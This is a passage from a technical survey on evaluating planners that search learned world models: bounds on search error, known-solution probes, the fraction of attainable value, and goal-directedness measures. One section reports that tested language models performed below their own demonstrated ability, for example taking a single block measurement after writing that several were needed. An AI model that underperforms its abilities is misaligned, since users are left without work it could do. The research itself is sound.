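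Rate-matched CEM solved 98 episodes that the released planner failed, but failed 24 that the released planner solved. The bound uses the net change of 74 episodes. You can't classify the 98 individually as search errors, because rerunning the released planner with a new seed might have solved some of them.

On Push-T, the better search mainly fixed near misses. With JEPA-WMs, failures in which only the pusher was out of place fell from 18 to 5. Each planner also had 16 other failures. A stronger search might avoid some of these, so they aren't proof of model error.

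Replanning hides part of the search error. In the 600 Wall and PointMaze episodes with DINO-WM and DDP-WM, rate-matched CEM had 110 failures after one planning round and the released planner had 179, a regret of 11.5 points. After three rounds, the counts were 6 and 33, and regret was 4.5 points. Measuring only final success would therefore miss more than half of the first-round difference between the two searches.

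The search also matters when comparing models. On Wall, replacing DINO-WM's predictor with DDP-WM's removed 2 of 13 failures, while keeping the predictor and changing the search removed 11. A ranking based on a few failures under one planner could easily depend more on that planner than on the models.

### Why the bound depends on the planner chosen

Rate-matched CEM changes several things at once, so Yin and colleagues tested which of them helps. On DDP-WM, they kept one action per block but reduced its initial standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.45, the standard deviation of block means under the released CEM. Failures rose from 18 to 44 in 450 episodes, compared with 36 for the released planner. Searching fewer dimensions was therefore not enough without a wide initial spread in the block means.

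The released CEM can reach that spread by starting every action with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5$, about 2.24. This leaves large variations within each block, but keeps the full 50-dimensional search. The results depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Failures, released CEM | Failures, wider initial spread | Failures, rate-matched CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| DDP-WM | 36 | 14 | 18 |
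| JEPA-WMs | 71 | 99 | 33 |

For DDP-WM, the wider spread would raise the lower bound on search error from 50% to 61% of the failures. Yin and colleagues keep the 50% figure because they had chosen rate-matched CEM before these runs. An evaluator who tried many planners and reported the best would benefit from luck in the test episodes, unless they confirmed the result on new ones.

A wide spread doesn't fully explain the results either. Colored noise, which changes slowly from one action to the next, explores block means about as widely as rate-matched CEM. With JEPA-WMs, it solved 53 of 96 Push-T episodes, compared with 62 for the released sampler and 75 for rate-matched CEM. On PointMaze, however, it did as well as rate-matched CEM. The bound holds without an explanation, but nobody can yet predict from these figures which search will be best for a new model.

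### When the best-scoring plan leaves the training data

Repeating actions hurt a planner that returns a single sample. JEPA-WMs includes a planner called NG, which runs CMA-ES. CMA-ES is a relative of CEM that also learns correlations between the coordinates of a plan. NG executes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, whereas the released CEM executes the mean of its elites.

With repeated actions, NG's successes rose from 35 to 54 of 96 on Wall and from 75 to 90 on PointMaze, though on PointMaze the two versions used different releases of the CMA-ES software. On Push-T, its successes fell from 52 to 34. Yin and colleagues looked more closely at the first 24 Push-T episodes.

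| Planner | Successes | Median predicted cost | Median realized cost | Moves outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, independent actions | 17 | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0% |
| CEM, repeated actions | 21 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| NG, independent actions | 11 | 0.123 | 0.278 | 5.6% |
| NG, repeated actions | 6 | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

A move here is the net displacement over one block of five actions. Repeating a large action five times moves the pusher far, and Push-T doesn't limit the size of actions. A single extreme sample can therefore leave the range of the training data in one block. The mean of CEM's elites is less extreme, and with repeated actions its predicted and realized costs nearly match.

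For NG with repeated actions, the median realized cost is four times the median predicted cost. Plans with larger actions tended to have larger prediction errors (rank correlation 0.77). These look like model failures, because the model predicted low costs for bad plans. But under Yin and colleagues' definition, the failures that CEM avoids count as NG's search error, so "search error" in their sense doesn't mean that searching harder would help.

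The released CEM shows little sign of this problem on Push-T. None of its moves in the 24 episodes left the training range, so rate-matched CEM can't have improved on it by pulling plans back towards the data.

### The known-solution probe

Jia and colleagues diagnose each failure separately. They start with a 30-step stretch of a recorded demonstration, replay its actions in the simulator and use the final image as the goal. The recorded actions are then a known solution. If CEM fails on the task, they score the known solution with the planner's own model and cost. Writing $\hat C$ for predicted cost, $\bar a$ for the known solution and $\mathcal{C}$ for the candidates that CEM tried, they call the failure a search failure if

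$$\hat C(\bar a) < \min_{a \in \mathcal{C}} \hat C(a)$$

In the earlier three-term split of regret, a search failure means that even the candidate that the model rates best has a positive search shortfall against the known solution. Researchers in machine translation had used a similar test, scoring a reference translation to see whether the search had missed something that the model rated higher. If it hadn't, they called the error a scoring failure, which is a model failure in the terms used here.

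In one Push-T example, the model predicted a cost of 0.091 for the known solution and 0.33 for the best of 900 recorded candidates, so the planner would have chosen the known solution if its search had generated it.

To check the labels, Jia and colleagues recorded 900 of CEM's 9,000 candidates on each of 64 Push-T development tasks and ran all of them in the simulator. CEM failed on 20 tasks. On 17 of these, the model ranked the known solution above every recorded candidate, and none of the recorded candidates worked. On the other three, at least one recorded candidate worked, but the model ranked a bad plan above it. A better ranking of the recorded candidates could therefore have fixed at most three of the 20 failures.

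They then ran the probe on other tasks. Goals on Wall don't come from demonstrations, so they wrote a path through the door as the known solution. On Meta-World, they chose stretches in which an object moves a lot, and required both the object and the robot's hand to end within 5 cm of their goals. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, they tested models trained on recordings of real robots.

| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
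|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, development tasks | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 |
| Push-T, official episodes | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T, official episodes | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Meta-World | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Meta-World | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

The labels don't depend much on which successful plan serves as the reference. Replacing the known solution with other successful plans left the label unchanged in all 20 development failures on Push-T and in 49 of the 50 Meta-World failures for which another successful plan was available.

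### A sound cost applied to wrong predictions

On Meta-World, the cost function itself seems to work. Jia and colleagues executed several plans per task and applied the cost both to the predicted final state and to the encoded image of the state the robot reached. They then computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). With DINO-WM, the AUROC was 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predictions.

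The median costs show the same problem. The model predicted a cost of 0.58 for the known solution, nearly twice the 0.32 it predicted for CEM's lowest-cost candidate. The realized costs were 0 for the known solution and 0.63 for the candidate.

The AUROC of 0.54 probably understates how well the model ranks plans in general, because CEM selected some of the compared plans for their unusually low predicted costs, and many of those plans failed. On a later set of Meta-World tasks, the median rank correlation between predicted and realized cost was 0.53 on 30 demonstration excerpts per task, which were chosen without the model. So the model's scores carry some information, but not enough to keep the planner from selecting plans that fail when it searches for the lowest predicted cost.

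A test on RoboCasa has less of this selection effect. Among 50 demonstration excerpts per task, DINO-WM's cost ranked a success ahead of a failure 89% of the time when computed from real outcomes, but only 55% when computed from predictions.

### Searching four times as much

If the labels identify the cause correctly, a larger search should be more useful on Push-T than on Meta-World. Jia and colleagues increased CEM's samples from 300 to 1,200 per iteration and compared the lowest-cost candidate from each search. For each task, they measured how much the candidate's predicted and realized costs changed. The last column gives the rank correlation between these changes across tasks.

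| Task and model | Successes, 300 samples | Successes, 1,200 samples | Regret against the larger search | Correlation of cost changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 8.3 points | 0.51 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 2.1 points | 0.24 |
| Meta-World, DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 | −1.8 points | −0.10 |
| Meta-World, JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 | 6.3 points | −0.02 |

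On Meta-World, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with either model, but these reductions were almost uncorrelated with changes in realized cost. Before measuring realized costs, Jia and colleagues had predicted correlations above 0.2 on Push-T and below 0.2 on Meta-World, and all four predictions held. The difference in correlation between the two environments is clear for DINO-WM, but for JEPA-WM its 95% interval includes zero.

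The success counts are less consistent. JEPA-WM gained more from the larger search on Meta-World than on Push-T, even though every Meta-World failure was a scoring failure. The Meta-World gain could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and in 9 of the 15 newly solved tasks the hand or the object ended within half a centimetre of the 5 cm limit.

The labels also did not predict which individual Push-T failures the larger search would repair. It repaired 16 of 52 search failures and 3 of 10 scoring failures, or about 30% of each. Adding 100 demonstration excerpts to CEM's final candidates repaired 30 of the search failures and none of the scoring failures. Good plans therefore existed for many of the search failures, and the model scored them well enough to select them, but the larger search often missed them even with four times as many random samples.

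Reducing the search didn't turn the Meta-World failures into search failures, because even a small search found plans that the models overrated. With 30 samples per iteration instead of 300 (450 rollouts in total), CEM still found a candidate whose predicted score was at least as good as the known solution's in all 39 failures across the two models.

### Making the model worse

So far, each environment seems to have its own kind of failure. To separate the effect of the model from that of the task, Jia and colleagues kept Push-T and the planner fixed and stored the predictor's weights at lower precision. The bits in this table are binary digits per weight, not bits of selection.

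| Precision | DINO-WM: scoring failures / all failures | JEPA-WM: scoring failures / all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 / 9 | 2 / 6 |
| 6 bits | 12 / 15 | 0 / 3 |
| 5 bits | 19 / 21 | 3 / 8 |
| 4 bits | 29 / 32 | 8 / 11 |
| 3 bits | 32 / 32 | 32 / 32 |

Each cell covers 32 development tasks, except for JEPA-WM at full precision, which has 31. Most failures become scoring failures at 6 bits for DINO-WM and at 4 bits for JEPA-WM. Some counts are too small to locate the change exactly, but the kind of failure clearly changes as the predictor gets worse, even with the same task and search.

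The type of failure can also depend on the distance to the goal. When Jia and colleagues doubled that distance on Push-T from 30 to 60 steps, 13 of DINO-WM's 25 failures were scoring failures, while 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 were still search failures. A label therefore describes a model on particular tasks, and an evaluator can't apply it to longer plans without testing again.

### A bound for many episodes, a label for one failure

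Yin and colleagues' method needs only a second planner and another evaluation run. It puts a lower bound on the share of search error over many episodes, but doesn't identify the episodes where that error occurred. Jia and colleagues' method labels individual failures, but it needs a known solution for the task and a record of the candidates that the planner scored. Jia and colleagues had only part of that record for the Push-T development tasks and Wall, so a few search failures could be reclassified as scoring failures if a missing candidate scored better.

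The two methods give different results for JEPA-WMs on Push-T. Yin and colleagues' lower bound is 13 of 34 failures (38%), while Jia and colleagues label 23 of 28 failures (82%) as search failures. The results are compatible because 38% is only a minimum, but the two percentages measure different things.

The same failure can count as a search error in one sense and a scoring failure in the other. NG's extreme Push-T plans could be an example if the model scored them better than a known solution and CEM would have avoided them.

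The reverse can also happen. In Gao and colleagues' problem with a tiny hidden target, every plan outside the target has the same cost, so the known solution has a lower cost than everything the planner tried. The probe therefore indicates a search failure. But no permitted planner can reliably find the target within the budget, so most of the failures count as model error under Yin and colleagues' definition.

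A search failure doesn't guarantee that a better search would succeed, either. Suppose the planner in the four-plan example had returned the fifth plan, with a predicted and realized value of 5. Plan A works and has a predicted value of 7, so the probe would report a search failure. But an exhaustive search of the same model would choose C, which has a higher predicted value than A but a realized value of 2. The probe only compares the known solution with the candidates already tried, and a longer search may find an overrated plan with a higher predicted value than any of them.

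Scoring failures have a similar limitation, because the model may underrate the known solution and still assign a low cost to another working plan that the planner never tried.

### Separating the predictor from the cost

Neither the bound nor the label alone shows whether a failure comes from a bad prediction or a bad cost function. Jia and colleagues could tell the two apart on Meta-World because they also had the simulator. The distinction matters in Singh's Two-Room experiment, where a new cost fixed most of the failures on distant goals. Among three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions worked best for long-distance planning under the original cost. The new cost was a second learned model, which Yin and colleagues' rules exclude, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the original failure was search error under their definition.

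A planner can also fail because it scores plans at the wrong point in time. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, 2026) studies planners that replan after executing only the first part of a plan. Scoring the predicted state at the end of the full plan can make a good model look bad, because the robot never follows the plan that far. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part fixed the problem on Push-T and Two-Room.

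The probe's result is also ambiguous when the goal lies beyond the end of the rollout. In Jia and colleagues' study, Meta-World's official protocol puts the goal 100 steps away, while a plan covers 30. CEM failed in 44 of 56 episodes, and the expert's first 30 actions never had a lower predicted cost than CEM's best candidate. These would count as scoring failures under the probe, but Alrasheed and colleagues found that a short-horizon planner fails to reach distant goals even when its predictions are perfect. Jia and colleagues therefore based their diagnosis on the shorter tasks, where a plan can reach the goal.

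They also cite a concurrent paper, Haoran Li's *Where Does Latent Planning Fail?*, for the 2026 NeurIPS workshop *Physical Understanding for Decision-Making*. By their account, Li attributes lost decision quality to prediction, the metric that scores the predicted state, or search, and finds that the main source changes with the setting.

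## Fraction of attainable value

A regret of 10 can be trivial on one task and a disaster on another, because regret comes in the task's own units. The fraction of attainable value removes the units by comparing the planner's improvement over random choice with the oracle's. If $J$ is average realized value,

$$F = \frac{J_{\text{planner}} - J_{\text{base}}}{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{base}}}$$

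The planner's gain over the base is the oracle's gain minus the planner's regret, so

$$F = 1 - \frac{\text{regret}}{\text{oracle's gain}}$$

A planner that matches the oracle scores 1, and one that matches the base scores 0. A negative score means a random plan would have been better on average.

All three values have to be realized values. In the four-plan example, the planner picked plan B, which had a predicted value of 9 and a realized value of 4. A random pick has an average realized value of 6 and the best plan has a realized value of 10, so the fraction is (4 − 6)/(10 − 6) = −0.5. Using B's predicted value in the numerator would give 0.75.

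Other papers report this fraction, or one minus it, under different names. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) calls it the oracle-normalized score and applies it to 37 gridworld tasks, with a random agent as the base and hand-written solvers as the oracles. The best agent, a small language model fine-tuned on the solvers' recorded play, scores 0.447. Zhang and Li report "normalised regret", which is $1 - F$ with a random candidate as the base and the best executed candidate as the oracle. Their worst result, 1.99 on recorded Meta-World actions, corresponds to $F = -0.99$.

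### A planner that pushes boxes

*Modeling What Changes* (Thakkar, Shah and Gote, 2026) tests two learned models on a simulated table with three boxes. A pusher has to bring one box to within 5 cm of a goal in at most 60 steps. The "dense" model predicts a new position for every box at every step. The "sparse" model first predicts which boxes will move and leaves the others where they are. Each model is used with the same CEM planner, which draws 256 plans in each of three iterations, looks 15 steps ahead and replans after every step. The oracle is the same planner with the true simulator.

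| Controller | Success rate | Fraction of attainable value |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, true simulator | 1.00 | 1 |
| Hand-written controller | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| CEM, sparse model | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Random actions | 0.15 | 0 |
| CEM, dense model | 0.00 | −0.18 |

The sparse model's fraction of 0.09 is not significantly above zero. Three training runs, each tested on 20 episodes, had success rates of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.30, and the lowest only matched random actions. Treating the 60 episodes as independent and the random rate as exact gives a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.24 for the fraction.

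The dense model failed in all 60 episodes. Thakkar and colleagues found that it predicts movements of 5 to 10 cm for boxes that nothing has touched, so a plan can score well without the pusher going near the target. The same search solved every episode in about 11 steps when it used the simulator, so the lost value here must come from the models, though the fraction alone wouldn't have shown that.

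### Six requirements for a measure of optimization

There is a formal argument for this kind of ratio. It comes from the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which was looking for something else. The setting is a finite set of outcomes with utilities $u$, a base distribution $p$, and the distribution $q$ that results from a plan. A measure assigns a score to $p$, $q$ and $u$ together, and it should meet six requirements:

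1. Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities or utilities never makes the score jump.
2. Scale invariance: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Shift invariance: so does adding a constant to every utility.
4. Zero for no change: a plan with the same expected utility as the base scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: of two plans, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
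6. Convex-linearity: if a coin flip decides between two plans, the score is the average of their scores, and likewise for uneven odds.

Requirements 2 and 3 exist because the unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Requirement 6 lets each outcome have its own score, just as entropy in information theory is the average information content of individual outcomes.

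The theorem is that a measure meeting all six can only be expected utility, rescaled:

$$\text{score} = c\,\left(\mathbb{E}_q[u] - \mathbb{E}_p[u]\right), \qquad c > 0$$

The factor $c$ may depend on the base and the utilities, but not on the plan. The proof has three steps.

1. Every distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so by requirement 6 the score is the average under $q$ of some per-outcome score $f$.
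2. By requirement 5, ranking plans by average $f$ is the same as ranking them by average $u$. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem implies that two functions that rank all gambles alike differ only in unit and zero point. So $f = cu + d$ with $c$ positive.
3. By requirement 4, the base scores zero, so $d = -c\,\mathbb{E}_p[u]$.

Requirements 2 and 3 then restrict $c$. It has to halve when every utility doubles, and it can't change when they all shift.

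The fraction of attainable value is the case in which $c$ is one divided by the oracle's gain. It meets all six requirements if the base and the oracle are fixed and the oracle does better than the base. Regret doesn't meet all six, because it changes with the units and isn't zero for a plan that equals the base.

The theorem was disappointing in its original setting, where the hope was to find a new quantity as fruitful as Shannon's information. It is more useful for comparing planners on one task, because any measure with these six properties ranks them by their average realized value, leaving only the unit to choose.

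Rank bits meet the two invariance requirements and convex-linearity but fail the other three. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the base and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A safe plan always gets the middle outcome, and a gamble is equally likely to get the worst or the best.

| Plan | Expected utility | Average rank bits | Fraction of attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
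| Gamble | 2 | 0.79 | −0.20 |

The gamble scores more bits even though it is worse than a random draw, which has an expected utility of 2.33.

You could also reject the requirements. Someone who wants money might take a menial job, or get away with an armed robbery that pays less. The robbery is surely harder to carry out, but under strict monotonicity it scores lower. If "optimization" means difficulty, requirements 4 and 5 are wrong. The usual defence is that only useful optimization should count.

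### The least divergence that does as well

Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that gives up only convex-linearity. It asks how far the base would have to move to reach an expected utility at least as high as the plan's:

$$G = \min_{r:\ \mathbb{E}_r[u]\, \ge\, \mathbb{E}_q[u]} D(p \,\|\, r)$$

If the plan is worse than the base, the score is negative, and its magnitude is the smallest divergence $D(q \,\|\, r)$ from the plan's distribution to any distribution as good as the base. Changes that don't raise expected utility do not increase the score.

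In the example, the smallest change that reaches an expected utility of 3 moves one sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best. This change measures 0.14 bits, so the safe plan scores 0.14. The gamble scores −0.02.

MPPI's trade-off led to nearly the same quantity as $G$, but with the two distributions in the divergence swapped. The order matters most near perfect success. When the only outcomes are success and failure, $G$ grows without limit as the success rate approaches 100%, while MPPI's version rises only to the rank bits of a success. If one base plan in ten succeeds, a planner that succeeds 99% of the time has a $G$ of 5.5 bits, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a $G$ of 8.5 bits. Their fractions of attainable value, measured against a perfect oracle, are 0.989 and 0.999.

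Garrabrant's measure needs no oracle, but averaging its scores gives the wrong answer. Two planners with the same base that succeed 44% and 80% of the time score 0.40 and 1.65 bits, for an average of 1.03 bits. Using each planner half the time gives a 62% success rate, which scores 0.86 bits. An evaluator would have to pool the outcomes before calculating the score.

### Attainable by whom?

A perfect oracle may be an unfair standard for an agent that could never match it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead divide by what the agent could achieve if it made full use of its own abilities. With $R$ for the total reward, $\pi_0$ for a policy that acts at random and $\Pi_c$ for the set of policies with the agent's level of capability $c$, they define goal-directedness as

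$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

One way to estimate the maximum attainable value is to test the parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then adds the errors from that test to the true heights, picks the two blocks that look tallest, and records the height of the resulting tower.

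Suppose there are four blocks, with heights spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. A tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average, and a tower of the two tallest is 17 cm. If a model measures blocks well enough to reach 16.6 cm but its towers average 16.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random choice. That is 1.2/2 = 0.60 of the attainable value, and the model's goal-directedness is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. All of them measured blocks less often when the measuring was part of a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one.

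The score also differs from plain performance. No model was perfect on a task that required planning two towers and then building them despite random disturbances, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1 because they built about as well as when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly flawless at building alone but no better than the others on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

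The weakness of this measure is its estimate of capability. If an agent also performs below its ability on the separate tests, its estimated capability is too low and its score too high. The denominator now also differs between agents, so the theorem no longer applies to comparisons between them, and a weak agent that uses its full ability can outscore a strong one that achieves more.

For a planner, the counterpart of capability is the world model, the cost function and the budget. Yin and colleagues' model error uses the same idea, since it is the failure rate of the best planner restricted to those three things. "Best" has to mean highest realized value. If it meant the best score under the model, the best planner in the four-plan example would be an exhaustive search, which would pick plan C. Plan C is worth 2, which is 4 less than a random pick. The deployed planner's choice is worth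 2 less than a random pick, so the ratio would be (−2)/(−4) = 0.5, which looks respectable even though the planner does worse than chance.

With the best permitted planner in the middle, the fraction splits into two factors:

$$\frac{J_{\text{planner}} - J_{\text{base}}}{J_{\text{optimal}} - J_{\text{base}}} = \underbrace{\frac{J_{\text{planner}} - J_{\text{base}}}{J_{\text{permitted}} - J_{\text{base}}}}_{\text{use of the model}} \times \underbrace{\frac{J_{\text{permitted}} - J_{\text{base}}}{J_{\text{optimal}} - J_{\text{base}}}}_{\text{what the model allows}}$$

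On Wall with JEPA-WMs, the released planner succeeded in 75.0% of episodes and rate-matched CEM in 90.6%. If random plans never succeed and an optimal policy always does, the released planner achieved 0.83 of rate-matched CEM's value, which was 0.91 of the optimal value (0.83 × 0.91 = 0.75). Another permitted planner might beat rate-matched CEM, so 0.91 is a lower bound on the fraction of optimal value attainable with the model, and 0.83 is an upper bound on the fraction of that attainable value the released planner achieved.

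### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach that needs no oracle. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better you can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues utility $u$ than by assuming that it acts at random. For one choice among $n$ actions,

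$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a) - \ln \tfrac1n\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a) \propto e^{\beta u(a)}$$

The policy $\pi_\beta$ is the most random one that achieves a given expected utility, and $\beta$ sets how competent it is.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse's moves also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. It gives those moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats. The first mouse therefore has 28% of the maximum MEG, although it gets 60% of the attainable value.

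$\pi_\beta$ has the same form as MPPI's target distribution, with a uniform base and $\beta$ in place of $1/\lambda$. For a single decision, MEG is the smallest divergence from uniform choice needed to achieve the agent's expected utility. This is the swapped version of Garrabrant's measure.

MEG also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time still scores 0.19, while its fraction of attainable value is −0.6. MacDermott and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than random. Planners need that correction because a misleading world model can consistently steer a planner away from its goal. But MEG can be extended to agents whose goals are unknown, by searching a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts their behaviour.

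Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective, because the result depends on how the evaluator models the agent and its goal. Most of their examples target MEG. If the maze contains no cheese, or a black hole swallows the mouse whatever it does, no strategy beats wandering at random. MEG is then zero for every behaviour, which they take to mean that all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. They also ask which goal is being tested (this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to hunger), and point out that the calculation becomes intractable once two mice react to each other.

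They are less critical of Everitt's version and suggest that accounting for capability could, in theory, handle the black hole. I don't think the formula supports this, because the numerator and denominator are both zero if every action leads to the same result.

The fraction of attainable value is also undefined there. That is arguably correct when nothing is attainable, but an evaluator has to check for this case.

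Deciding which goal to test is easier for a planner, because its designers wrote the cost function and evaluators don't have to infer the goal from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists what such an inference requires, including full observability and an agent that maximizes utility perfectly, and considers these conditions unlikely to hold for language models. Evaluators of a planner still have to choose how to measure value, and on Push-T it matters whether that measure includes the pusher's final position.

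### Saturation, small denominators and weak oracles

Near the top of the scale, large improvements look small. On Wall, changing the search raised DINO-WM's success rate from 91.3% to 98.7%, cutting failures from 13 to 2 in 150 episodes. If random plans never succeed and the oracle always does, the fraction rises only from 0.91 to 0.99. Yin and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed episodes beside the success rate for this reason. On PointMaze, DINO-WM with rate-matched CEM had no failures in 150 episodes, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 2% at 95% confidence.

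A small denominator causes the opposite problem by making tiny differences look large. Zhang and Li executed every plan in CEM's final round on Push-T. In the table below, the base is a random plan from that round, and the oracle picks a successful plan whenever there is one.

| Model and rollouts | Random plan | Top-scored plan | Oracle | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-WM, 320 | 1.8% | 18.1% | 26.4% | 0.66 |
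| DINO-WM, 320 | 2.0% | 16.7% | 23.6% | 0.68 |
| JEPA-WM, 9,000 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 68.8% | 0.00 |
| DINO-WM, 9,000 | 60.4% | 61.8% | 63.9% | 0.40 |

The results with 9,000 rollouts are only weak evidence that DINO-WM is far better than JEPA-WM at choosing among its final plans. Over 144 episodes, the oracle succeeds in only about three more than the baseline for JEPA-WM and five more for DINO-WM, so one more success would raise JEPA-WM's fraction from 0 to about a third. The baseline is also unusual because the search has already selected these plans, so the fraction measures only the last choice among them.

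Small denominators can also distort an average. Suppose a planner gains 8 on a task where the oracle gains 10, and loses 0.3 on another where the oracle gains 0.1. The fractions are 0.8 and −3, and their average is −1.1. Dividing the planner's total gain by the oracle's gives 7.7/10.1 = 0.76. Berseth averages the fractions of separate tasks, while Zhang and Li divide totals. The ratio of totals is more stable, but it makes sense only if all the values are in comparable units.

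A weak oracle raises the fraction, sometimes above 1. On Two-Room, Gao and colleagues' full method succeeded 99.2% of the time and their exact-dynamics planner 85.5%, for a fraction of at least 1.16. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) reports a similar case. The agent flips one cell of a 32-cell binary tape at each step, a hidden rule then updates every cell, and the goal is to turn them all to zero. A random-shooting planner that knew the rule but looked only eight steps ahead succeeded 18.7% of the time. An agent that had to infer the rule succeeded 20.2% of the time, for a fraction of 1.08.

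A misleading score is harder to notice when it is below 1. When Alrasheed and colleagues moved the target beyond the end of the rollout, the learned planner's success rate nearly halved, but its fraction rose from 0.83 to 0.98 (if random actions never succeed) because the oracle's success rate fell by a larger proportion.

### Success rates and near misses

Changing the units of value doesn't affect the fraction, but any other change to the scale can. When value is measured by success rate, a box that ends 6 cm from its goal counts the same as one that never moved. Thakkar and colleagues also report how far the box ended from its goal, so readers can recalculate the fraction with negative distance as the value.

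| Controller | Final distance | Fraction by distance | Fraction by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, true simulator | 0.1 cm | 1 | 1 |
| Hand-written controller | 4.5 cm | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| CEM, sparse model | 20.4 cm | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Random actions | 28.1 cm | 0 | 0 |
| CEM, dense model | 31.8 cm | −0.13 | −0.18 |

The sparse model's fraction triples, from 9% to 28%, when it is calculated from the box's final distance to the goal instead of the success rate. All three of its training runs left the box closer to the goal than random actions did, including the run whose success rate was no better than random. The hand-written controller's fraction falls, because it tends to leave the box just inside the 5 cm limit, which lowers its distance score more than its success rate. Which figure better describes the sparse model depends on whether a box that stops 20 cm from its goal is of any use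 to the person who wanted it moved.

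## What happens when the search runs longer

Most evaluations execute only the plan that a planner returns at the end of its search. Researchers can also execute the planner's earlier plans to find out whether the extra search improved the plan or only its predicted value.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, compared the rewards a learned model predicted for a plan with the rewards the plan earned when executed. On Cartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, the two roughly agreed. On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, gradient descent found plans with high predicted rewards but much lower real ones, and CEM did the same to a lesser extent. Boney and colleagues warned that "a more efficient trajectory optimizer is more likely to fall into this trap".

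Two studies from November 2026 measure the effect in planners that search latent world models, one mainly with CEM and the other with gradient descent.

### CEM on Wall, one iteration at a time

Tian and colleagues ran the released CEM planner for DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems. After every iteration, they executed the mean of the current distribution in full, without replanning.

| Iterations | Rollouts | Nominal CEM bits | Success |
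|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3,300 | 37 | 56% |
| 30 | 9,000 | 100 | 39% |
| 60 | 18,000 | 199 | 28% |

The nominal count grows by 3.3 bits per iteration regardless of how the plan changes. Success peaked at iteration 11. After that, the plan's predicted cost kept falling while its realized cost rose.

Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from single iterations. When two candidates' predicted costs differed by 1, their realized costs differed by an average of 0.85 at iteration 10 but only 0.44 at iteration 20, by which point CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

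Extra iterations did more harm than extra candidates. With 900 candidates in each of 30 iterations (27,000 rollouts), the planner succeeded 45% of the time, which is not significantly different from the standard 39%. With 300 candidates in each of 60 iterations, it used fewer rollouts (18,000) and did much worse.

The declines were smaller on two tasks with LeWM, where success fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on Two-Room. Picking the best of 30 iterations after seeing the results partly selects for luck, so Tian and colleagues also chose a stopping point using separate problems. Stopping there gave 56% success on Wall and 68% on Cube, but 77% on Two-Room, no better than the full search.

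### Problems solved and then lost

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but its execution does not. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has optimized until a classifier confidently mislabels them. To measure how often a search ends this way, let $S_t$ be the set of problems that the plan after iteration $t$ solves, and let $T$ be the last iteration. The adversarial rate is

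$$\frac{\left|\,\bigcup_t S_t \setminus S_T\right|}{\left|\,\bigcup_t S_t\right|}$$

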